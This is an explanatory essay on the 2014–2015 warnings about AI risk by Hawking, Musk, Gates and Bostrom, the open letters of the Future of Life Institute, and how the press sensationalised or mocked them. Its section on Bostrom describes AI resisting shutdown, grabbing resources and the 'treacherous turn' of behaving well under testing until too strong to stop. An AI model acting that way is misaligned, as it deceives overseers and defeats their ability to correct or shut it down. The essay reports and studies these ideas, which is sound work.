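# The press backlash against warnings of AI risk in 2014 and 2015

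## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the people who gave them

In 2014 and 2015 several famous people warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control, and some said it might destroy humanity. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case for the warnings in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which was published in the summer of 2014 and which Musk and Gates both recommended. Newspapers and websites covered the warnings widely, often with pictures of the robots from the *Terminator* films. Several leading AI researchers ridiculed the idea. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award, a mock prize for enemies of technology, to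 "alarmists" about AI.

Bostrom calls a danger of this size an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

### AI and its safety researchers in 2014

Nothing of that kind existed or was close in 2014. In a newspaper article, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) gave three examples of recent progress, which were self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the talking assistants on mobile phones. The software that helped Hawking to communicate predicted his next word from the words he had used before, much as a phone does with text messages, according to The Conversation. Gates thought in January 2015 that computers would become very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and that robots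 would learn to pick fruit or move a hospital patient, as Design News (2015) reported.

The safety community, meaning the researchers, institutes and funders working on the risks of advanced AI, was tiny. Hawking and the other writers of the newspaper article could name only four non-profit institutes that did serious research on the subject, and an earlier version of the article, which Wei quoted at the time in *We should take Skynet seriously*, called them "small". Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, still ran on volunteers. The list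 of early signatories to FLI's open letter of January 2015, as *AI Magazine* printed it under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), includes only five people who worked at MIRI and seven who worked at FHI.

These people also knew each other. Hawking, Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board (Moss, 2014), and Musk joined the board in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had co-founded both CSER and FLI. The warnings were therefore less independent than a newspaper reader might have supposed, though Gates held no post at any of the four institutes.

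### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's case begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The book takes this argument from an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. A brilliant machine might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi for ever, even though cleverness and good sense seem to go together in everyday life. Bostrom also argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily discover what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral facts exist, the machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty makes a person grasp them or care about them.

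Bostrom thinks that even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might be dangerous. The next step in his argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, thinks better, has better technology and controls more matter and energy. The pi machine therefore has a reason to resist being turned off and to build more computers, even without malice or a survival instinct. A modest goal would not obviously make a machine safe. One built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using up resources to check that it had made 32. Humans are potential obstacles to such machines, use the same resources, and are made of atoms the machines could use.

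Plenty of agents have reasons to grab resources and never get far, because other agents stop them. Bostrom conceded in the 2012 paper that the reasoning may fail for an agent among rivals of similar power. That is why speed matters so much in the book. Bostrom treats the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a certain point the machine supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one, and growth accelerates unless the difficulty rises as steeply. One project could then get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate rise likely enough to take seriously, though he did not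 rule out a slow one.

The philosopher John Danaher set out the argument step by step on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). In his account, if the first superintelligence can gain a decisive lead, may have goals alien to ours, and will probably want ever more resources, then it could have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. The conclusion is only that this could happen, and Danaher called even that highly speculative.

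Bostrom's objection to testing the machine in a closed environment first is what the book calls the treacherous turn. A machine with unfriendly goals, if it is clever enough to know it is being tested, does best by behaving well until it is too strong to stop. The book extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a version in which the AI doesn't scheme. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy pleases everyone by giving useful answers and earning money, until it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Danaher thought Bostrom's reply had a serious drawback, since it seems to imply that no amount of good behaviour could ever show a machine to be safe. He was unsure whether Bostrom would accept that, or would say that enough good evidence ought to lower the probability that the machine is dangerous.

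The claim about speed drew objections from people who knew the argument well. Brundage (2015) reported two in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental tools, which many people in many places improve, so one project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more money on a technology makes it progress much faster. Brundage judged that the book "hardly settles the issue" but had shown that the possibility was worth researching now.

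Bostrom was cautious about dates. In the book, he gives human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and writes that superintelligence might follow fairly soon after. He thought the outcome could range from extremely good to extinction.

### The warnings in order

The first public warning came before the book. In April 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek published an article in the *Huffington Post* to coincide with the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a machine. The *Independent* ran a version of it on 1 May. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They did not oppose building AI, which they thought might help to end war, disease and poverty, but they complained that so few people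 were studying how to avoid the risks.

On 3 August (2 August by some accounts), Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "[p]otentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduced a second, gloomier message, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it "increasingly probable" that they were. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) American readers could not easily check the book for themselves, because it came out in the United States only on 1 September (*What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, East Idaho News, 2014).

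Musk coined the most famous phrase of the period on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, where he had come to talk about rockets and Mars. Someone in the audience asked whether he planned to go into AI and whether the technology was ready for wide use. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", said he was "increasingly inclined" to favour some regulatory oversight, and then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." The questioner asked if that meant no HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on the trip to Mars. Musk answered that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" in comparison. MIT News' report on the celebrations, *AeroAstro turns 100*, covered the reusable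 rockets but did not mention the demon remark.

Hawking's best-known warning also came in answer to a question about something else, the new version of his speech technology, as RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) explained. The BBC asked the question in an interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. Hawking said that the primitive AI of the day was very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

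On 11 January 2015, after a closed conference in Puerto Rico, FLI published an open letter in a very different tone. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) welcomed the progress of AI and recommended more research on making it "robust and beneficial". Its plainest sentence was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence, which helps to explain why Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind signed it alongside Hawking, Musk and Bostrom. Tegmark (2015) complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* that within a day media had described the letter as "apocalyptic".

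Gates also voiced concern on 28 January, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption, but wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* gave the reply in full.

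### How the claims differed

Headlines tended to make these people into a single chorus. Their words, set side by side, are less uniform.

| Warning | How likely | How soon | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, April and May 2014 | Possible; AI may be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity | No date | Research |
| Musk, August 2014 | "Potentially" worse than nuclear weapons; humans as a mere boot loader "increasingly probable" | No date | Great care |
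| Musk, October 2014 | "Probably" the biggest existential threat | No date | Perhaps national and international oversight |
| Hawking, December 2014 | "Could" end the human race | No date | Nothing specific |
| FLI open letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | No date | Research |
| Gates, January 2015 | Enough "to be a concern" | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | Nothing specific |

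Musk's "probably" ranked AI above other threats, and a person can think AI is the largest danger humanity faces while thinking disaster unlikely. The boot-loader message is the only entry in the table in which anyone called a bad outcome probable. Hawking said that AI "could" end the human race, but also that humans "would be superseded" once full AI existed, which leaves little room for a good result.

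Nobody in the table said the danger was close. The warning was that making human-level machines safe might take decades of work, so the work should start early. Brundage pointed out that critics who answered Musk and Gates by listing what AI could not yet do had missed this. Tegmark came closest to a forecast when he reported that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference gave better than even odds to human-level machines within their lifetimes.

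Only Musk spoke of regulation, and he did so tentatively. Gates shared his worry but did not call for regulation. A year later, he told Reddit users that he had seen no concrete proposal for regulating AI (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*).

### The weapons letter of July 2015

FLI hosted a second open letter in 2015, this one about autonomous weapons. Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned of machines that pick out and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. It said such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and warned of an arms race, after which they would be cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous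 weapons beyond meaningful human control.

None of this depends on Bostrom's argument, because a quadcopter can kill the people its owner wants dead without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. Hawking and his three co-writers had already put autonomous weapons among the near-term problems in their 2014 article. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. The signatories of the January 2015 letter were concerned with the long-term question and wanted research, while those of the July letter were concerned with the short-term one and wanted a ban.

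Journalists often treated the two letters as one anyway, which was easy to do because FLI was behind both and Musk, Hawking and Russell signed both. The research agenda attached to the January letter also listed legal and ethical questions about autonomous weapons, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots was pleased to note. When the bioethics news site Gènéthique (2015) reported the July letter, it singled out Musk and Hawking as signatories who had already voiced concerns about AI, and described FLI by its work on human-level AI and existential risk. Yet many experts had signed as well, and Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers alongside 17,190 other people. The researchers also worried about publicity, writing that AI weapons built by others could tarnish their field and create "a major public backlash against AI".

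## Terminator pictures and headlines about the end of humanity

By the time FLI hosted the weapons letter, it had already seen reporters turn a much milder document into frightening news. That coverage was sensational, meaning it made the warnings more extreme or more certain than their authors had. An alarming story isn't necessarily sensational in this sense. Musk did talk about summoning a demon, so a reporter who quoted the remark wasn't exaggerating.

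Reporters typically took a cautious document, led with its most famous author or signatory, and added a more frightening remark that person had made on another occasion. They seldom invented anything. An editor then illustrated the story with a robot or a film still and wrote a headline to match. Each change was small, but a reader who glanced at the picture and the headline saw their combined effect.

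### The January 2015 letter in the news

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 11 January 2015 is a good example because it is short and easy to compare with the stories about it. Its most alarming phrase is "potential pitfalls", and the institute also expressed hope in it that AI might help to end disease and poverty. Professors of computer science and heads of company laboratories fill the top of its list of prominent signatories, while Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th.

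The technology site CNET covered the letter the next day. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Statt put this machine decades away, but wrote that experts were already preparing for the time machines become smarter than people, "when -- not if". Neither the machine nor the prediction is in the letter. Two paragraphs later, Statt fairly quoted the letter's actual recommendation. The article's photograph appears to have shown an ape-like walking robot called Charlie, judging by a copy of the article in the blog post *And just how do you stop every government or scientist from doing* (2015). The caption said Charlie might be useful on the Moon or might be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction".

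The process is easier to follow in BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. The first sentence names Hawking and Musk but no AI researcher. Above it is a video clip from an interview the BBC had broadcast six weeks earlier, in which Hawking says that humans would be superseded. The middle of the story is a reasonable summary. AI has become better at speech recognition and translation, it might help to end poverty, and researchers should study its effect on jobs and find ways to limit the damage if a system breaks down. The ending returns to December, with Hawking's line about the end of the human race and a warning of "a rampant AI answerable only to itself". Only the words "in early December" indicate that these sentences, the most frightening in the story, had nothing to do with the letter.

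The headline was the least accurate part, because the signatories had not pledged to rein in research. They recommended "expanded research", and several of them ran laboratories that did such research.

Other outlets made similar choices. Live Science's headline, *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*, attributed to scientists an instruction that nobody had given. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* took the word "pitfalls" from the letter, but described AI as "society-friendly robots" and repeated the older remarks by Hawking and Musk. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) treated the story as a joke, with "Rise of the Machines" above it and a plea, written as a cough, not to enslave us. *Scientists and Engineers Warn Of The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence* (Luntz, 2015), on the popular science site IFLScience, had a picture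 caption about acting now "to prevent the creation of terminators".

Some coverage was less sensational. The Phys.org story *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety* (2015) had a sober headline and opening, though it ran with a photograph of a humanoid robot. io9's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* reported that the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research.

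### Sofge's attack on the stories

That same week, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the journalist Erik Sofge called the BBC's headline a falsehood and accused journalists of lying to their readers. Sofge's main complaint was that little work had gone into the stories. Neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the letter. Instead of interviews, they used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher. Sofge suspected that this was partly deliberate, because experts in the field "tend to point out that the theater isn't on fire".

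Sofge then did some of the missing interviews. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and contributed to the letter, said it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. A mortgage lender's software, for instance, might dig so far into an applicant's data that it unintentionally broke privacy law. Selman said AI taking over was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had written almost only about superintelligence. FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

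Sofge was right about the BBC's headline and the missing interviews, but made the letter sound more innocent than it was. FLI described its own mission as reducing existential risk, so the BBC was correct to mention that. The research document attached to the letter had a section on superintelligence, as Sofge acknowledged. FLI had also kept the press away from the conference so that the 70 or so researchers could speak freely, which left journalists with little information beyond the letter and its famous signatories. Musk then announced a $10 million gift for research, which FLI would distribute, and talked in a video about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Sofge added a note to the article, admitting to having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

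Selman and Musk had signed the same letter for different reasons. Its mild wording made that possible, and it also let reporters choose whose reasons to write about. It wasn't dishonest to mention what a signatory had said six weeks earlier, and readers might reasonably have wanted to know, but Hawking's view came to be taken for what everybody had signed.

FLI seems not to have resented the press coverage. Galef (2015) announced the letter on FLI's website in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* and listed the CNET, BBC and Popular Science articles together as samples, without comment.

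### "Our worst mistake in history"

Much the same thing had happened in May 2014. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking and three co-writers warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. io9's headline, *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, made AI itself the mistake. The headline kept the word "could", but Klee, in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, remarked that it "may as well be italicized", since a measured column had sent people into a panic.

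Other headlines omitted the "could". On the website Neatorama, Alex (2014) quoted the four scientists' article at length under the headline *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*, although the article expresses no terror. TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) quoted the "worst mistake" line accurately, but the scientists had not written about robots.

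Three of the four names also dropped out of the coverage. The *Independent* started this by putting only Hawking's name in the headline. Even Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute credited the warning to Hawking alone, although it understood that the mistake was dismissing the danger. Leaving out Russell did the most harm, because he was the only AI researcher of the four and critics would soon object that the people giving the warnings were not AI experts.

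Klee's correction went too far the other way. It reduced the article to the idea that maybe computers shouldn't be in charge of nuclear weapons. Hawking and the others had written that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history, unless people learned to avoid the risks. A reader of Klee's piece could conclude that the scientists were not especially worried.

Press coverage after Stephen Hawking's BBC interview in December 2014 made direct use of science fiction films. South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking warns Terminator-style artificial intelligence could wipe out humankind* carried a still of Christian Bale in *Terminator Salvation*. In a few lines, the magazine Dazed mentioned Elon Musk's remark about a demon, Nick Bostrom (whose name it misspelt), *Terminator* and *I, Robot*, and it ended by advising everyone to stockpile weapons. The quotations in the coverage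 were usually genuine. After Hawking's death in 2018, Snopes checked his line about the end of the human race and confirmed that he had said it.

### Consciousness, evil and robots

Tegmark criticized the typical article on AI risk in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. Its headline says Hawking warns that the rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind, and its picture shows an evil-looking robot with a weapon. Tegmark found such articles almost impressive because they sum up so neatly the scenario that AI researchers *don't* worry about. He counted as many as three misconceptions in them, about consciousness, evil and robots.

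A machine can be dangerous without being conscious, since a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. To the objection that machines can't have goals, Tegmark answers that a heat-seeking missile has one in the only sense that matters here, because it steers towards its target, and that its lack of inner life wouldn't reassure anyone running away from it. A machine could also do harm without being evil, just as people can build a hydroelectric dam on top of an anthill without hating ants. It wouldn't need a robot body either, because with an internet connection it could make money, manipulate leaders, or pay people who didn't know what they were working for.

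Without the pictures and headlines, the warning is Bostrom's claim that a very capable machine with the wrong goals is dangerous. Tegmark gave Scientific American the example of a car ordered to get its passenger to the airport as fast as possible. The passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

Tegmark blamed the misconceptions partly on news outlets, because frightening stories sell. He argued that bad coverage could also make people think they disagreed more than they did. A sceptic who knew Gates's views only from a British tabloid, for example, might think Gates believed superintelligence was imminent. This seems plausible, but Tegmark had no figures on how often it happened.

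### Complaints about robot pictures

Tegmark also sympathised with roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, who felt that the tabloids had demonised them with pictures of red-eyed metal monsters. AI researchers who agreed with Tegmark about little else shared his irritation. According to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, LeCun complained that the picture used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent", but thought that things were improving. Charlie the walking robot shows that "100 percent" was an exaggeration, though an understandable one.

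The complaints were still going in 2019, when a new Terminator film came out and BBC News' *Why Terminator* asked researchers what they thought of it. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, skipped over Terminator stills as if they were adverts, and wanted journalists to show the cubicles where people develop AI. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge assumed that any story with such a picture was clickbait. The reporter admitted that Bryson had a point, then asked readers whether they would have clicked on the article without its picture of a killer robot.

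Some researchers tried to change the pictures used in AI coverage. Teemu Roos, a Finnish professor of AI, tells interviewers not to use Terminator images if they ever want another interview, according to the University of Helsinki's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher complained more broadly that the usual blue-tinted, rather masculine robots depict an imagined future, while readers already have plenty of AI on their phones. The researcher recommended Better Images of AI, a non-profit project.

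The objection to the pictures has held up better than the reassurances that often came with it. In the 2019 story, Bengio said that superintelligent systems were very far off, and Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said that uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was not going to happen. Four years later, Bengio and Hinton both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the "risk of extinction from A.I." with pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 they signed another, which urged a ban on developing superintelligence, and The Daily Beast did not exaggerate when it ran the headline *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

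### Whether the comparison is wrong

Most people who worried about AI risk did not want it associated with *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put Terminator pictures on every article, and the journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged the cause. The pseudonymous writer skluug quoted both and disagreed in *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

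The argument's premises are that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. In skluug's view this is a perfectly adequate summary of the case for worrying, and it is also the plot of the film.

The machines in the Terminator films don't hate people, though critics of the comparison usually say they do, and that a real superintelligence would merely find people in the way. In the first film, a military computer network called Skynet gets smart and sees all people "as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. This is close to Bostrom's point that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being turned off. Skynet also learns "at a geometric rate" in the second film, which resembles the rapid growth in Bostrom's book. The critics may have been thinking of *The Matrix*,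 skluug suggested, because a machine in that film gives an impassioned speech about humanity being a plague.

The essay deals with several other objections. One is that time travel is absurd, but nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about time travel. Another is that the war in the film is roughly a fair fight and a war against a superintelligence would not be, but that would make the real war worse. A third is that some researchers expect a different sort of disaster. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described machines that seek influence because it helps them reach their goals. The journalist Dylan Matthews took this to mean persuasion and contrasted it with *The Terminator*. Christiano replied that influence included control of the military.

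skluug suspected that the real motive for rejecting the comparison was a fear of sounding silly. That seemed both dishonest and short-sighted, because people find the film silly largely *because* an AI exterminates humanity in it. Anyone who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines wiping out humanity will only confuse the listener. Films might even help. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out at about the time that the effort to track dangerous asteroids was winning political support.

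The commentator Matthew Yglesias, whose interview with Piper had provoked the essay, took skluug's side in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring. He thought the useful part of the films is Skynet, which starts a nuclear war off screen, and that the android with the shotgun is a distraction. He also thought the films get the politics right. The heroine blows up the company that is building Skynet, but the third film reveals that this only delayed it, because rival armies will not stop developing such systems. But Yglesias was not sure it mattered much whether the public understood any of this.

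Forum readers objected mainly to the robots in the Terminator comparison. The films spend hours showing people beat androids in physical fights, so viewers may conclude that androids are the danger and that people can win. Others thought the comparison would put off engineers and officials, who decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time and might assume that the worry came from the cinema. skluug conceded that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, that "stop saying it's not" was too broad, and that the essay should have dealt with the killer robots. But skluug still thought that a listener who hears only what AI risk is *not* like may remember nothing.

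Sofge and the roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson had raised a more basic objection in 2014. In Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil*, Sofge agreed that Skynet acts without malice, but considered its abilities pure fantasy. Wilson said that a typical AI has a very limited set of inputs and outputs, and that a general one would be "overkill for any problem". If Wilson was right, both the film and the warnings were wrong, because both assume a machine with very broad abilities. In 2022 Yglesias cited PaLM, Google's new language model, as a clear step towards such a machine.

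Tegmark's list of misconceptions, which includes evil, consciousness and robots, helps to show how apt the comparison is. Evil is missing from the first two films, but Skynet "becomes self-aware" and robots fill the screen. The comparison therefore works for the machine's motives but fails for nearly everything a viewer sees. A newspaper still of a metal skeleton conveys none of Skynet's reasoning, so someone could accept skluug's whole argument about the plot and still think that the pictures of 2014 and 2015 misled people.

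References to the *Terminator* films were more apt in coverage of the July 2015 weapons letter, which was about armed machines. TechRadar's *Rise of the machines* opened with the fear that the films might prove prophetic.

### Amplification and hostility

Some writers took the warnings seriously and helped publicize them, even though their stories opened with a frightening robot. The io9 article with the back-to-front headline welcomed having someone as famous as Hawking get the word out. Luntz, whose article carried the caption about terminators, wrote that Hawking could hardly be dismissed as a Luddite.

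Sofge's hostile 2014 article mocked Hawking for being "afraid of robots, because they might turn evil" and compared talk of Skynet to an article on British national security that counts on King Arthur waking up. Yet the piece by Hawking and his three co-writers mentions neither robots nor evil. Sofge had made the same mistake as the enthusiasts who wrote the sensational headlines, though he found the imagined warning ridiculous and they found it alarming. He also wrongly described Hawking as a Nobel Prize winner, and he would soon scold other journalists for careless reading.

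The press coverage may have helped FLI collect signatures. The Register counted more than 150 names on the January letter on the 12th, and a day later Luntz put the number at well over a thousand. It had reached nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that winter (Future of Life Institute). Anyone could sign, and nobody recorded how many signatories first heard of the letter from a story illustrated with a robot.

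## How much of the coverage was fearful and how much was hostile to the warnings

LeCun said that the picture was "always" a Terminator, and Sofge accused journalists of frightening their readers. To find out whether they were right about the press as a whole, somebody has to gather and count a large number of articles, including the dull ones, because a collection of bad headlines can't settle it.

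Articles about AI in these years were mostly of three kinds. Alarming articles repeated the fear that AI could escape human control, as the CNET and BBC stories did. Debunking articles called the fear silly or premature, as Sofge's did. Everyday stories covered a product, a company or some research without mentioning the fear. Some articles were mixed, since a reporter could open with Hawking and close with a researcher who disagreed. Only the debunking articles were a backlash against the warnings, and if most coverage consisted of everyday stories, then neither alarm nor backlash dominated the press.

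### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, contains the count that best covers the period. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles, from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found over 8,000. Three people hired through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks read each paragraph, rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked any particular hopes and fears they found. Fast and Horvitz discarded irrelevant paragraphs and grouped the rest by article.

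Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, but optimistic articles remained the majority of the two.

Fear of losing control of AI grew. The paid readers found scenarios like Skynet or the film *Ex Machina* in more than three times as large a share of AI articles in recent years as in the 1980s. Between 2010 and 2015, the newspaper attached the subject keyword "doomsday" to AI articles unusually often. People who complained about doom had therefore noticed a real change, but such fears were still rare. Fast and Horvitz counted only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few extra articles could change the trend considerably.

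Some of the 231 paragraphs were probably counted by mistake, because a tick from one reader was enough. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, the military use of AI, by reading the ticked paragraphs themselves, and found that 81% did express it. Requiring two ticks would have removed the errors but also 41% of the genuine cases, which they thought was too many to lose when such paragraphs were so rare.

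They also tested whether the rise was limited to the *Times*. They trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise the fear of losing control, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear rose there too. This makes it less likely that a few editors at the *Times* caused the trend, though people on Reddit may have been discussing the same news.

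Neither measure can identify articles that debunk the warnings. If a researcher laughs at Skynet in a paragraph, a reader might mark it as mentioning loss of control, and also as optimistic because it is cheerful about the future of AI. Even if the *Times* had doubled its mockery of Musk, these figures would not show it.

### The charge of negative bias

Some AI researchers believed that bad press, and Terminator pictures in particular, had made the public afraid of AI. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, called this belief "Terminator Syndrome" and worried that researchers who held it would give up on journalists and the public before any real conversation had begun. To test the belief, they ran news data from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores how positive or negative a text is, and did some qualitative analysis.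 Their evidence did not support the claim that coverage of AI was negative.

This is a fair answer to a sweeping complaint about the media, but a weaker answer to one about 2014 and 2015, because two years of gloomy coverage could easily go unnoticed in six decades of data. The scores also can't be used to test the part of the complaint about pictures, because the program scores only the text, and a calm article gets the same result with or without a photograph of a metal skeleton above it.

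Even for words, the scores are hard to interpret. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund objected in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) that sentiment studies such as this one often rely on "black-box" methods, which give a number without showing what produced it. A negative score might come from an article about killer robots, a column that calls Musk hysterical, or a hopeful report on a program that detects cancer, since cancer is a gloomy subject. Fast and Horvitz had paid human readers partly because ordinary sentiment analysis does not measure optimism and pessimism about the future.

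### Other counts that include 2014 and 2015

Other researchers who sampled newspapers also found more positive coverage than negative. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) used trained students to classify 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic of 143 articles and science and technology of 96. Threats were the main topic of only 34, and 17 of those weighed risks against benefits. When journalists mentioned risks, they wrote most often about the technology's shortcomings, job losses and privacy. They tended to be vague about threats to human existence.

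Before 2015, most of the articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample were positive or mixed. But the sample includes few articles from those years, because it follows the volume of news and newspapers published far more about AI later in the decade. Judging by the yearly percentages, it has about ten articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015, too few to say much about the months after Musk's remark about the demon. Chuan and colleagues report that threats came up most often in 2018, long after the warnings.

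Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, sorted 1,039 *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles on AI and automation from 1985 to 2020 by how they presented the technology. Hopeful presentations, such as AI as a "helping hand", were more common than "Frankenstein's monster", in which AI threatens humanity or what it means to be human. The Frankenstein category also included machines that take people's jobs, and it was prominent in articles about work, so its articles were often less dramatic than the name suggests. They thought that coverage had been gloomier until the end of the 1990s and more hopeful afterwards. Fast and Horvitz had found more optimistic than pessimistic coverage throughout, so the two teams evidently used different criteria for hope and gloom.

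One of the pessimistic categories in this study is "shortcoming", for articles saying that AI doesn't work very well. Fast and Horvitz likewise listed lack of progress among the fears. These categories make sense in a study of attitudes to AI, but they make it hard to tell how the press treated the warnings. In 2014 people often cited the weakness of existing AI as a reason not to worry. An article making that point would count as pessimistic about AI even if its author was trying to reassure readers.

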